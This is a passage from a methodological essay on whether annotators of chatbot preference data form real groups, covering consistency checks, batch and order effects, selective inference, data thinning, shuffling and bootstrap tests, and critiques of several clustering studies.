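Another weakness of the inconsistency ratio is that it measures spread across different prompts on one theme, not across repeats of the same prompt, and prompts on one theme can differ in how harmful they are. Suppose ten prompts run from 1 to 10 in harmfulness, with prompts 1 to 5 about privacy and 6 to 10 about violence. One annotator gives 100 to every prompt above 5 and 0 to the rest, while another gives 100 only to prompts above 8. Both apply a fixed rule to the same ranking, so neither is inconsistent in the ordinary sense. But the stricter annotator has an average rating of 50 and a ratio of 0, while the more permissive one has an average of 20 and a ratio of 0.84. Differences in thresholds could therefore account for some of the correlation. They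 can also have the opposite effect, since an even stricter annotator who gave 100 to everything above 2 would have an average of 80 and a ratio of 0.84.

Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing high-inconsistency annotators flips the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts, in simulations that draw five annotators at a time. Their appendix lists 17 prompts that flip when only the more consistent half of annotators vote, and 11 that flip when only the less consistent half do. If the 18.6% combines both counts, removing the less consistent half alone flips about 11%. If a high inconsistency ratio partly reflects a high threshold for calling something harmful, the filter also removes people with a real view about harm, and a developer who filters before looking for groups could remove a real group.

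The ratios varied continuously from person to person, so there was no separate set of bad annotators to remove. An algorithm that divided these annotators into a consistent group and an inconsistent one would be splitting a continuum. Demographic and psychological traits barely predicted the ratios, and Ghafouri and colleagues also say that contradictions persisted among people who passed attention checks.

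### Different readings of the question

Annotators who answer consistently can still disagree because they read a word such as "helpful" differently. The question then lacks measurement invariance, which means it doesn't measure the same thing in every group. Suppose somebody writes that their dog has died and asks what to do. One answer explains how to arrange a cremation, and the other offers sympathy. An annotator who takes "helpful" to mean "informative" picks the first, and one who takes it to mean "supportive" picks the second.

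Both annotators would pass the consistency checks, because they would choose the same answers next week and with the order reversed, and show the same pattern on other sad prompts. Changing "helpful" to "useful" probably wouldn't expose the problem either, because "useful" is ambiguous in the same way. An algorithm would find two stable, well-separated clusters even though the annotators might want exactly the same chatbot.

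*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) gives a formula that shows the limit of consistency checks. Annotator i's own view of the right label for item j equals μ(j) + δ(i,j), where μ(j) is the population's shared interpretation of the item and δ(i,j) is the annotator's stable departure from it. The recorded label also includes measurement error. Repeating questions can separate that error from δ, but it can't show how much of δ comes from what the annotator wants and how much comes from what the annotator thinks the question means.

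Sometimes there may be no clear line between an annotator's preferences and their reading of the task. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, imagine a tired and worried user who asks a chatbot about their health. The best answer depends on how an annotator ranks accuracy, referring people to experts and reducing anxiety. The question "Which output is better?" leaves that ranking to the annotator, a freedom Buyl and colleagues call "alignment discretion". An annotator might put referral first because they think chatbots should send people to doctors, which is a preference, or because they assume the developer wants caution, which is a reading of the task.

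In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for the causes of disagreement in two datasets where several people had compared the same answers. Annotators disagreed about which answer was better in 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2, not counting pairs where everyone chose a tie or had only a slight preference. The researchers read samples of the pairs that annotators disagreed on and identified ten causes, in four classes. A pair can have several causes, so the percentages for the causes add up to more than 100.

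| Class | Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Underspecified prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Length | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | What the chatbot is able to do | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
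| Errors | Errors and made-up facts | 14% | 24% |

These causes of disagreement differ in how likely they are to create preference groups. Someone who likes short answers probably likes them on many prompts, so disagreement about length could separate people quite consistently. Disagreement over an underspecified prompt may not carry over to other prompts. For example, when two chatbots were told to pretend to be a database server, one described itself in the role and the other printed a command prompt. An annotator who prefers the command prompt won't necessarily prefer the more literal reading of other requests. Disagreement about errors may depend on who noticed the mistake, and the same people may notice mistakes repeatedly because they know more or read more carefully. That would produce a stable cluster even if nobody likes errors.

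Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual tastes, not annotators' mistakes. The table is good evidence that the answers differed in ways people could disagree about, but weaker evidence about the annotators' tastes, because the researchers inferred the causes by reading the answers and did not ask the annotators to judge the same pairs again. If one answer is long and the other short, an annotator without a settled view on length could choose either, and the pair would still look like a disagreement about length. The analysis also concerns pairs of answers, so it doesn't show that the annotators who chose the short answer in one pair did so in the next.

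### Conditions that annotators share

Annotators can show the same pattern of answers because they share working conditions, most simply the mix of prompts they receive. Suppose everybody prefers a short answer to 80% of factual questions and 20% of requests for advice. If factual questions make up 80% of one batch and 20% of another, with requests for advice making up the rest, annotators will choose short answers 68% of the time in the first batch and 32% of the time in the second. A method that ignores the prompts could split the annotators into a group that likes brevity and a group that doesn't, although they all have the same preferences.

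Instructions can have a similar effect. In *Activating the Annotator* (2026), 60 people went through an extra step that prompted them to draw on their own experience, and 44 did not. The first set gave higher harm ratings on average (3.12 against 2.78) and differed in which social groups they thought the material targeted. The step may have helped people notice harms they would otherwise have missed, in which case their ratings are better. But a developer who used the step in only some batches could mistake its effect for a difference between two kinds of people.

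Screen layout can change how people answer. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) cites an experiment by Beck and colleagues in which annotators judged whether tweets were hateful and whether they were offensive. With both questions on one screen, they called 41.3% of tweets hateful and 40.0% offensive. In a version that put the questions in a set order, the figures were 39.3% and 33.8%. Small changes in presentation don't always matter. *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (2026) reports that when 30 new people judged 30 items with slightly different wording, their average ratings correlated at 0.97 with the originals, compared with 0.98 when the wording stayed the same. But those were judgements of probability, and an average can stay the same while individuals' answers move in opposite directions.

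The day someone works may also affect their labels. For *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two annotators labelled instances of a figure of speech in research papers, and one of the available labels was "annoying". One annotator gave that label to 5.6% of items from 2026 papers in the first batch and 10.0% in the second, which they labelled on a different day. The rate was flat within each batch. If the data had used a new ID for each session instead of one for each annotator, this person could have looked like two people with different thresholds.

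Tiredness changes the pattern of answers over a longer period. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) followed three annotators over successive batches and measured how many times in a row they gave the same label. The average run grew from about 1.4–1.5 labels to 1.7–1.9, most clearly for two of the three, and agreement fell most steeply in the batches where very long runs became common. Tired people who fall back on the same label will agree with one another for a reason unrelated to the texts.

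The texts an annotator has just read can also affect how they judge the next one. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), one annotator noticed that after reading several highly subjective texts, they scored the next ones as less subjective than they otherwise might have. Each annotator saw the texts in a different random order, so this effect would mostly have added noise. If everyone in a batch had seen the same order, it would have pushed all their scores in the same direction.

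### What shared conditions do to the statistics

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, offer a simple model of these effects. They are mainly concerned with stress. An annotator who has spent a long time with distressing material might, for example, start to favour answers that give immediate emotional validation. If p₀ is the usual probability of preferring an answer, the probability under stress or some other shifted condition is

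p_shift = p₀ + δ(x)

where the size of the shift, δ, depends on the prompt x. (This δ is unrelated to the one for an annotator's stable departures.) If a fraction f of all judgements come from shifted conditions, the pooled probability is

p₀ + f × δ(x)

With f = 0.2 and δ = 0.15, the pooled probability moves by only 3 percentage points. The shift doesn't average out as the dataset grows, because it is always in the same direction. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk write about pooled reward models, but the model also implies a problem for clustering. An algorithm that compares annotators with one another compares p₀ with p₀ + δ, which differ by the full 15 points. If the same people keep working under the same conditions, the difference will also appear in their new judgements.

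Shared conditions also make a dataset less informative than its size suggests. Ratings from the same batch tend to resemble one another, so each one adds less than an independent rating would. The design effect measures this loss:

design effect = 1 + (n − 1) × ρ

Here n is the number of ratings in each batch and ρ is the correlation between ratings from the same batch. With 50 ratings per batch and a correlation of only 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.05 = 3.45, so 1,000 ratings in 20 batches would be equivalent to about 290 independent ones. In Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's example, batches of 200 with a correlation of 0.1 give a design effect of 20.9, and 1,000 ratings are equivalent to only 48 independent ones.

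Ignoring the correlation between ratings in the same batch can make a chance difference look like a real group. Suppose two candidate groups each consist of ten whole batches of 50 ratings, and one group picks the short answer 8 percentage points more often than the other. If all 1,000 ratings were independent and annotators picked the short answer about half the time, a gap at least this large would occur by chance in about one in 90 datasets. With a design effect of 3.45, it would occur in about one in six.

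Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk use illustrative values of ρ and acknowledge that nobody has directly measured it for the annotators who compare chatbot answers. They also have no direct evidence that stress changes these annotators' preferences, since the evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling. However, the formula is standard, and a developer who records which batch each rating came from can estimate ρ from their own data. The estimate is easiest to interpret when the developer assigns both people and prompts to batches at random. Otherwise, ratings in a batch may resemble one another because its annotators come from the same place and really want the same things.

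### Answer order and answers from AI

Some annotators may favour whichever answer comes first, or whichever comes second. In the data behind *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026), the order of answers was random and people chose the second one almost exactly 50% of the time. This suggests little bias on average, but individual annotators could still be biased, because people who favour the first answer can cancel out people who favour the second.

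Suppose that annotators choose by position on 40% of comparisons, with half of the annotators always taking the first answer and half the second. On the other 60%, each half is evenly split between the two answers. If everyone sees each pair in the same order, one half picks the first answer 70% of the time and the other half 30% of the time, and agreement-based clustering could separate them after about 20 shared comparisons. Randomizing the order once per pair doesn't prevent this, because all annotators still see the same order. If the order is randomized separately for each annotator, the habit only adds noise, because the answer shown first to one person may be shown second to another.

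Annotators who ask a chatbot which answer to pick could form a cluster of their own. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) proposes a framework for testing whether a language model's labels can pass for human ones. Undetected, such labels would enter the data as people's preferences. In *Automated Concept Discovery*, three language models agreed with one another on about 80% of comparisons and with people on about 70%. If people agree with one another no more often than the models agree with people, annotators who rely on chatbots would agree with one another unusually often, and a developer might mistake them for the clearest preference group in the dataset.

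Answer order might help to expose them. All three models favoured the second answer, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose it more than 60% of the time. A rate of 60% would be hard to distinguish from 50% in one person's 20 comparisons, but obvious across a cluster of 100 people who each made 20. This test works only if the order was random and the developer recorded it, and it would not detect a chatbot without this bias.

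## Testing whether the data contain groups at all

Suppose 100 annotators differ in how much they like short answers, and their positions follow a single bell curve. This population has no groups. If a developer runs k-means with two clusters, it will still split the annotators near the average, with about 50 on each side. The upper half will average 0.8 standard deviations above the overall average and the lower half 0.8 below it. The two clusters will account for 2/π, or 64%, of the variance in annotators' positions.

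A t-test would seem to confirm the split. It divides the difference between two averages by its standard error, and values beyond about 2 usually count as significant. The averages of the two halves are 1.6 standard deviations apart and the standard deviation within each half is 0.6, so the standard error is 0.12 and t is about 13. The silhouette score is about 0.55, which many researchers would consider respectable.

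Splitting the data down the middle may explain only slightly more of the variance when the groups are real. If the population consisted of two equal groups, each with its own bell curve and with averages two standard deviations apart, the split would explain 68% of the variance, compared with 64% for a single bell curve.

Some procedures also cannot find that the annotators form a single group, even when they do. Mohammadi and colleagues used the silhouette score to choose a number of clusters from 2 to 20, and that score is undefined for a single cluster. *Beyond Majority Voting* fixes the number of clusters before the algorithm runs.

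### Testing groups on the data that formed them

A t-test assumes that the developer chose the groups without using the measurements. But k-means puts the high values in one cluster and the low values in the other, so a large difference is guaranteed. Gao, Bien and Witten (2020), in *Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering*, demonstrated the problem with 2,000 simulated datasets, each containing 100 points that differed only by chance. They clustered each dataset into three and ran a standard test on a random pair of the clusters. It produced far too many small p-values. (A p-value is the chance of a difference at least as large as the observed one if no real difference exists.)

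Holding out some of the annotators doesn't solve this. Suppose the developer finds the cut using 50 of the annotators in the bell-curve example, then sorts the other 50 by which side of it they fall on. The held-out annotators didn't influence the cut, but the developer still used their positions to sort them, so t will be about 9. Gao and colleagues tried this too, assigning each held-out point to a cluster according to its nearest neighbours, and the test was again badly wrong.

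Their remedy is selective inference, which allows for the fact that the data chose the groups. The p-value becomes

P(distance between cluster averages ≥ observed distance, given that the algorithm returns these clusters)

To calculate it, they imagine sliding the two clusters together or apart and work out at which distances the algorithm would still have found them. In one of their examples the averages were 4 units apart, and the algorithm would have returned the same clusters at any distance from 2.8 upwards. The fair comparison is therefore only with distances above 2.8. Suppose that, for groups fixed in advance, chance would produce a distance of at least 4 once in 3,000 datasets and at least 2.8 once in 50. The ordinary p-value would be 0.0003, but the selective one would be 50/3,000, or 0.017. (The full method also conditions on some other features of the data to make the calculation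 possible, which costs it some power to detect real differences.)

*Selective inference for k-means clustering* (2022) extends the method to k-means. *Testing for a difference in means of a single feature after clustering* (2023) extends it to testing one feature at a time, so a developer could check, for example, whether two clusters differ in their preference for brevity. *Post-clustering difference testing* (2022) proposes three more methods for single features.

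These tests suit annotator data rather badly. Dharamshi, Neufeld and colleagues (2023) point out in *Generalized data thinning using sufficient statistics* that the analyst has to specify the whole clustering procedure in advance, and that exact versions usually require normally distributed data. A developer who tried several feature sets and kept the one with the neatest clusters did not specify the procedure in advance, and twenty yes-or-no choices per person are not normally distributed.

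### Splitting each annotator's answers

Data thinning avoids the double use of data by splitting every observation into two independent parts. *Data thinning for convolution-closed distributions* (Neufeld, Dharamshi and colleagues, 2023) gives recipes for several kinds of data. To split a normally distributed measurement x with error variance σ² into equal parts, the developer draws the first part from a normal distribution with mean x/2 and variance σ²/4, then subtracts it from x to get the second. The errors in the two parts are independent, so the developer can form clusters on the first parts and test them on the second, with every annotator present in both.

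Dharamshi and colleagues, for example, looked for dates when the variability of the wind changed in an Irish town. When they tested the dates on the same data they had used to find them, nearly half were significant at the 5% level. When they used thinned data, 3 of 53 were significant, about as many as chance alone would produce.

The recipe for normal data works only if the developer knows the error variance. If the true variance is 1 and the developer assumes 0.5, the two halves of each measurement share some error and have a correlation of about one third, even when all annotators are the same. Spurious clusters found in the first half would partly reappear in the second. Assuming too large a variance makes the correlation negative, which can hide real differences. *On Data Thinning for Model Validation in Small Area Estimation* (2026) adds that error estimates from thinning are right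 on average across possible datasets, but not necessarily for the one at hand.

Thinning is simpler for counts. If an annotator chose the short answer in 12 of 20 similar comparisons, Neufeld and colleagues' method amounts to randomly splitting the 20 answers into two sets of ten. But Dharamshi and colleagues prove that no method can thin a single yes-or-no outcome, so a dataset with one comparison per annotator can't be thinned into one part for finding clusters and another for testing them.

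A developer who has each annotator's separate judgements can hold out some of the items instead of using a special algorithm. Holding out the same items for everyone is best where possible. Otherwise, the clusters may differ on the held-out judgements only because their members saw different prompts.

Even a valid test can find a real difference between two clusters when the data contain no groups. In Gao and colleagues' model, every point has its own true position, and the null hypothesis is that the two clusters have the same average true position. If the bell curve in the opening example came entirely from chance error, a valid test would usually find no difference. If it came from real differences in taste, the test should find one, because the upper half really does like short answers more than the lower half. Testing on held-out items has the same limitation, since it can show that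 annotators differ in some lasting way but can't distinguish a continuum of tastes from two types.

### Shuffling annotators

Another way to check for lasting differences is to shuffle the annotators' identities. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) did this with the written explanations annotators gave for their labels. For each item, the researchers kept all the responses but reassigned them randomly among the people who had answered it. This preserves everything about the items and removes any consistency within a person. They then measured how much of the variation in each feature of the explanations was associated with the annotator, and repeated the shuffle 5,000 times.

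In the VariErr dataset, annotators accounted for an average of 3.9% of the variation, compared with 0.6% after shuffling. In the R2 dataset, the figures were 12.9% and 0.7%. Both p-values were 0.0002, the lowest possible with 5,000 shuffles. This is strong evidence that the annotators had persistent styles of explaining. A developer could run the same test on preferences by shuffling, within each pair of answers, which annotator made which choice. Lasting differences in noise scale would also produce a significant result, as would differences in threshold if the data were ratings.

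*Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) uses random partitions of the annotators to test whether a grouping accounts for polarized answers. This makes sense for groups that a developer defines in advance, such as nationalities, but the test the paper describes compares the observed value with the average over the random partitions, which makes significance too easy to reach. If the observed value is one standard deviation above that average, about 16% of random partitions would score at least as high, yet with 100 partitions the t-statistic would be 10. Counting the partitions that score at least as high as the observed value avoids the problem.

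Random partitions are the wrong comparison for clusters scored on the same data that an algorithm used to find them. If a developer splits the bell-curve data in half at random, t will lie between −2 and 2 about 95% of the time, whereas the k-means split gives a t of 13. The clusters will score higher than random partitions almost every time, whether or not groups exist, because k-means searches for a split with a large difference. The comparison becomes fair when the developer scores both on held-out judgements.

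### Twenty-one annotators of Reddit summaries

*Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity*, by Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha, does not compare its results with chance. The researchers trained a language model on annotators' comparisons of Reddit post summaries. The model learned to predict the annotators' choices and learned an embedding for each annotator, a short list of numbers that represents the person. The researchers then calculated the cosine between each pair of embeddings, which is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite.

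In the first experiment, with 21 annotators and 8 numbers each, the paper describes one pair as highly positively correlated at 0.80 and another as highly negatively correlated at −0.88. Chance can produce such values easily. If two directions in d dimensions are random, the probability density of their cosine c is proportional to

(1 − c²)^((d − 3)/2)

With d = 8 the exponent is 5/2. Integrating the two tails of this curve gives the share of random pairs whose cosine is large in absolute value: 1.0% reach at least 0.8, and 3.6% reach at least 0.7. The 21 annotators make 210 pairs, so chance alone would give about 2 pairs beyond 0.8 and 7 or 8 beyond 0.7, and the paper lists 2 and 7.

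The match is striking, but it doesn't prove the embeddings are random. The paper may have listed only some of the large cosines. Trained embeddings also may not point evenly in all directions. If they all share a component, for example, large positive cosines will be common even without groups. Shuffling the annotators' identities, retraining the model and counting the large cosines again would give a better baseline.

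The larger embeddings show no more sign of groups. For 40 annotators with 16 numbers each, the paper lists four pairs beyond 0.6, where random directions would give eight or nine. For the original 21 annotators, also with 16 numbers each, it lists values of 0.45, 0.41 and −0.38, but about 15 pairs of random directions would exceed 0.45. If those three values were among the largest, the annotators were more spread out than random directions would be.

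Shashidhar and colleagues formed two groups from this last set of embeddings and trained a reward model for each. The pooled model correctly predicted 52.1% of test choices, and the group models predicted 53.2% and 52.7%. All three did only slightly better than a coin toss, so they had learned very little about anyone's preferences. The researchers conclude that the group models align better with their users, though they call the work preliminary. The paper doesn't report how many test comparisons each figure is based on. With 10,000, the standard error would be about half a percentage point, compared with gains of 1.1 and 0.6 points.

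The researchers did not compare their groups with random ones. They could have divided the 21 annotators at random into two groups of the same sizes, trained a model on each, and repeated this many times. If random groups also scored around 53%, the gain would have come from something other than the grouping, such as luck in training. If they scored about 51%, because each model had less data, the original grouping would have helped more than it appears to.

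### A silhouette score that depends on processing

How a developer processes the data before clustering can affect how separate the clusters look. In *Voices in a Crowd*, Vitsakis, Parekh and Konstas (2024) searched for shared perspectives in two datasets, one of which had 784 annotators judging whether sentences from news articles were politically biased. They trained several models to predict each person's label for each sentence, then clustered the models' internal representations, which are long lists of numbers.

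For the model that the researchers considered best, k-means on the full representations gave a silhouette score of 0.01. The score rose to 0.53 when they first reduced the representations to two dimensions with UMAP, a method that tries to keep neighbouring points together, and to 0.54 with principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions of greatest variance. Both higher scores passed the researchers' threshold of 0.5 for moderate clusters. A Gaussian mixture, another clustering method, scored 0.00 on the same model's representations, even after either reduction.

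The initial score could be low even if the data contained groups. Suppose two groups lie four standard deviations apart in one direction, and another 499 directions contain only noise. Members of the same group are typically √1,000, or 31.6, apart, and members of different groups are typically √1,016, or 31.9, apart. The silhouette score is therefore about 0.01. It would be about 0.7 in the one direction that separates the groups, so reduction can reveal real groups by discarding noise.

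Reducing the data to two dimensions can also make a continuum look more clustered than it was, and a score of 0.53 in two dimensions doesn't show which has happened. A single bell curve cut in half scores 0.55, but that is for one dimension and two clusters, so it isn't a direct benchmark for two dimensions and 19 clusters. To get one, the researchers would have to put data without groups through the same reduction and the same search.

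Vitsakis and colleagues tried between 2 and 19 clusters and adjusted the settings to maximize the silhouette score. Their best model scored highest with 19 clusters, with or without reduction. That was the most the search allowed, so the limit may have determined the number of clusters.

The researchers also inspected the clusters. PCA had given the highest score, but the clusters found after it mostly reflected either the codes that identified annotators to the model or similarities between sentences. The researchers preferred the UMAP clusters, partly because 37% of them had a political make-up clearly different from the whole dataset's. But small clusters differ from the whole by chance, and the researchers did not compare this figure with one for random clusters. One of the clusters they present as a minority voice contains the same sentence labelled both "biased" and "not biased", which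 would be unexpected if its annotators shared a view.

Vitsakis and colleagues clustered pairs of a text and an annotation, so one annotator could appear in many clusters. Even well-separated clusters of these pairs wouldn't show that the annotators themselves fall into groups.

### Simulating annotators who share preferences

The most general check is to generate artificial data without groups, cluster them the same way as the real data, and see whether the real clusters look any better. Hennig and Lin (2015) propose this for cluster analysis in general in *Flexible parametric bootstrap for testing homogeneity against clustering*. The artificial data come from a null model, which describes the data as they would be without groups and should include every feature of the real data that doesn't count as clustering.

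For annotators, a good null model should include personal thresholds and noise scales, since both can produce clusters. For ratings, it is the earlier rating equation with one change:

y(i,j) = b(i) + a(i) × u(j) + e(i,j)

The preference score u(j) now belongs to the answer alone, so everybody has the same preferences. For comparisons, the threshold cancels and the model is

P(annotator i prefers A to B) = σ(a(i) × (u(A) − u(B)))

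The developer then follows four steps:

1. Fit the null model to the real data, estimating the shared scores and how much thresholds and noise scales vary between people.
2. Simulate a complete dataset from the fitted model, keeping the real record of who judged which items, in which batch and in what order.
3. Run the entire clustering procedure on the simulated data, including any dimension reduction and any search over settings or numbers of clusters.
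4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times and count how often the simulated clusters score at least as well as the real ones.

If m of N simulated datasets score at least as well as the real data, the p-value is (1 + m)/(1 + N). With 999 simulations, 19 of which score at least as well, it is 20/1,000, or 0.02. Training a large reward model 999 times would take far too much compute, but 19 simulations are enough to reach significance at the 5% level if the real data outscore all of them. A developer can also use a small model with a few features of each answer, as long as the same model is used for the real data.

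Step 1 can make the simulated annotators too varied, so that real groups may fail to stand out. Suppose annotators all have the same threshold and say yes to half of 20 items on average. Their observed yes rates will have a standard deviation of 11 percentage points by chance. If the developer treats each observed rate as that person's true rate and simulates 20 new answers, chance adds variation a second time and the standard deviation rises to 16 points. It is better to estimate how much the true thresholds vary and draw new ones from that distribution.

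To test the three clusters that Mohammadi and colleagues found among annotators of sexist tweets, the developer would simulate people with smoothly varying thresholds labelling the same 58 blocks of tweets, calculate the same three features, and cluster the simulated people with every K from 2 to 20. If the silhouette score often reached 0.43, the three clusters would be no better separated than those from a single population with varying strictness.

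*Beyond subjective and objective in statistics* (2015), which describes a test of this kind, warns that rejecting a "straw man" null model is easy and uninformative. A significant result is evidence of clustering only if the null model is about as good as a model without clusters can be, so it makes sense to try a series of null models, each more flexible than the last.

| Null model | How simulated annotators differ | What a rejection suggests |
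|---|---|---|
| Identities shuffled within items | Only by chance | Annotators differ in some lasting way |
| Shared preferences | Thresholds and noise scales | Preferences differ, or something else is missing from the model |
| Shared preferences with batch effects | The same, plus shifts common to a batch | The same, but working conditions are a less likely cause |
| Continuous preferences | All of these, plus smoothly varying preferences | Preferences may form separate groups |

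Only the last comparison directly tests whether there are groups. It is also the hardest to win, and many datasets will probably be too small for it. A developer can check whether a dataset is large enough by simulating data with two groups of known size and separation and counting how often the procedure detects them. If it usually misses groups that would matter in practice, failing to find any in the real data is not evidence that none exist.

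### Choosing the number of groups

Adding clusters always reduces the variance left within them, so that variance can't choose K by itself. The gap statistic compares the reduction with what happens in data without clusters:

gap(K) = average log W(K) in reference data − log W(K) in the real data

W(K) is the total squared distance of points from their own cluster's centre. The reference data are usually spread evenly over the range of the real data. A common rule is to take the smallest K whose gap is at least as large as the gap for K + 1, after allowing for simulation error. Unlike the silhouette score, the gap statistic is defined for K = 1. The table shows the share of the variance that remains within clusters when annotators differ on one dimension.

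| Population | K = 1 | K = 2 | K = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even spread (the reference) | 100% | 25% | 11% |
| One bell curve | 100% | 36% | 19% |
| Two groups, four standard deviations apart | 100% | 19% | 13% |

If the data follow a single bell curve, splitting them helps less than splitting the reference, so the gap is correctly largest at K = 1. If the data contain two groups, the first split helps more than it does in the reference and the second helps less, so the gap is largest at K = 2. An evenly spread reference is a poor choice if annotators differ in strictness or come from different batches. Hennig and Lin's method instead simulates data from the fitted null model and compares the score at each K with the distribution of scores for simulated data split into the same number of groups.

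The Spanish annotators in Mohammadi and colleagues' study show why a reference matters. Using three clusters instead of two reduced the average distance between an annotator's yes rate and the cluster's average from 9.9 to 5.9 percentage points, a fall of 40%. Evenly spread yes rates, which contain no groups, would show a fall of a third if the algorithm cut them into three equal slices instead of two. Part of the 40% fall also came from the poor starting point, since one of the two original clusters mixed very strict annotators with very lenient ones. A fourth cluster hardly changed the silhouette score (0.355 against 0.349) and produced two clusters whose average yes rates were only 2.4 points apart.

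For a mixture model, the natural measure is held-out likelihood. The developer fits the model with one group, two groups and so on to part of each annotator's record, then calculates how probable each version makes the remaining choices. In the earlier example, hard assignment split indifferent annotators into groups that chose answer A 69% and 31% of the time. On the comparisons used to form the groups, the average log-probability of a choice is −0.62 with two groups and −0.69 with one, so two groups look better. On new comparisons, where everyone still picks at random, it is −0.77 with two groups and −0.69 with one, so held-out likelihood correctly selects one group.

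The selected K is less reliable as a count of groups when annotators really differ. If a preference is spread evenly across the population, one type leaves all of the variance unexplained, two leave 25%, three 11%, four 6% and five 4%. Each extra type improves predictions slightly as long as there is enough data to estimate it, so the selected K will tend to grow with the dataset. A developer who found four types last year might find six this year in the same population with more data.

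### Why stable clusters can still be spurious

Developers often check clusters by resampling. They draw a new sample of annotators from the dataset, cluster it again, and measure how often two people who shared a cluster before still share one. Instability is a useful warning because clusters that came from chance error usually change a lot, especially if the new run uses different comparisons from the same people.

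Stability is much weaker evidence in favour of groups, because a cut through a continuum can be very stable. Suppose a developer takes two samples of 1,000 annotators from the same bell curve, measures their positions accurately and runs k-means with two clusters on each. The two cuts will be so close together that, on average, they would assign only 2% to 3% of annotators to different clusters, even though the population contains no groups.

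Strictness and carelessness can be equally stable. An annotator who says yes to 22% of tweets in one half of the data will probably say yes to about 22% in the other, and someone who rarely reads the answers will be hard to predict in both. Clusters based on these habits will reappear in every resample.

What the developer can learn also depends on what is resampled. Running the algorithm again from new starting points shows only whether it settles on the same solution. Resampling annotators shows whether the clusters depend on who took part, and splitting each person's comparisons in two shows whether they depend on particular answers. None of these checks will expose clusters that reflect which batch of items each annotator received, because annotators keep the same batch in every resample. For example, someone whose batch contained few sexist tweets will look strict in both halves of it.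 To detect such clusters, the developer would have to give the same people items from other batches, or at least leave out whole batches and see whether the same kinds of cluster return.

### Types or a continuum

Even if annotators have lasting differences in preference, they may not form separate types. Comparing a mixture model with a single shared reward model can't show whether they do, because the mixture will perform better either way.

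A mixture with enough types can approximate any distribution as closely as the analyst likes. Vij and Krueger (2017) use this deliberately in *Random taste heterogeneity in discrete choice models*. They represent travellers' tastes by a grid of points, each with its own share of the population, and estimate both the points and the shares. They fit models with hundreds of points, and describe an analysis of vehicle choices in which Train (2008) used as many as 233,280. Nobody would treat each of those points as a real kind of driver. According to Vij and Krueger, most mixtures that researchers fit have three or four types. These types may also only approximate a distribution that has no groups, although their small number makes it more tempting to treat each one as a real kind of person.

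A fairer test is whether a mixture of a few types predicts held-out comparisons better than a continuous model, such as a low-rank reward model whose weights follow a normal distribution. If the continuous model predicts as well or better, there is no reason in the data to prefer types. If the mixture predicts better, there may be types, or the normal distribution may be the wrong shape. Vij and Krueger note that a normal distribution is symmetric and has a single peak, so it fits badly when tastes are lopsided. A mixture could then predict better because it can be lopsided. The developer should try continuous distributions with other shapes before concluding that the annotators fall into groups.

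A developer can also plot a histogram of the annotators' records. As the earlier example of ten comparisons showed, two sharply opposed groups leave fewer people in the middle than an even spread does.

When the groups are more similar, the gap in the middle closes. For two equal groups with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, a histogram of 20 choices per person has a single peak. Two peaks start to appear only after about 25 comparisons per person, or about 100 if the probabilities are 0.55 and 0.45. These totals count only comparisons between a short and a long answer. PRISM has about 19 such comparisons per person, so a developer could detect sharply opposed groups but would have little chance of distinguishing mildly different ones from a continuum.

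## Testing whether a group shares preferences

If a clustering beats chance, the annotators differ in some lasting way. They may differ in their preferences, but also in how strict or careful they are or how they read the question, so the developer still has to find out what the members of a cluster share. Some tests use existing judgements, and others need new answers from the same annotators.

### Predicting held-out choices

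Developers usually defend a set of groups by showing that a separate reward model for each group predicts its members' held-out choices better than one pooled model does. Groups with identical preferences can pass this test if they differ in how carefully their members choose. In the earlier example, everyone preferred A to B by the same amount, but careful annotators, whose choices followed their preferences closely, picked A 88% of the time, and careless ones picked it 57% of the time. If half the annotators are careful and half are careless, a pooled model gives every annotator a 73% chance of picking A. The average log-probability of a held-out choice is −0.59 under the pooled model and −0.52 under separate models for the two halves, so the separate models predict better.

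Differences in threshold can have an even larger effect on yes-or-no labels. Suppose both halves of the annotators rank the tweets the same way from least to most sexist, but one half calls 22% of them sexist and the other calls 64% sexist. As before, the two halves give opposite labels to 42% of the tweets. A pooled model can match only one half on each of those tweets, so it gets at most 79% of the labels right, while separate models could get them all right.

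A fairer baseline is a single shared reward model with a personal threshold and noise scale for each annotator. In both examples it would predict as well as the group models, so the developer would learn that the groups add nothing. Raj built such a model for PRISM by training a reward model on the pooled comparisons of 1,113 participants and then fitting personal offsets and slopes to its scores. The pooled reward model correctly predicted 64% of the choices of 278 other participants.

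A positive slope never changes which of two answers scores higher, so this kind of adjustment can't raise the share of comparisons that a model predicts correctly. Group models that raise it must predict different winners for different groups on some pairs, so this test is related to the reversal test. However, careless choices make a pooled model less accurate, so a model trained only on careful annotators may do better for that reason alone. Estimating the noise scales while training the shared model reduces this problem because it gives careless choices less weight.

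Comparing real groups with random groups of the same sizes, as suggested earlier for the Reddit annotators, controls for the extra parameters and lucky training runs that come with using several models. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (Orlikowski, Röttger et al., 2023) used this control to test demographic groups. The data were toxicity labels from 5,002 annotators, about 22 labels each. The baseline was a shared language model with a separate final layer for each annotator. A second version added a layer for each demographic group, and a third kept those layers but shuffled the annotators among the groups. The table gives the macro-F1 scores for women and men.

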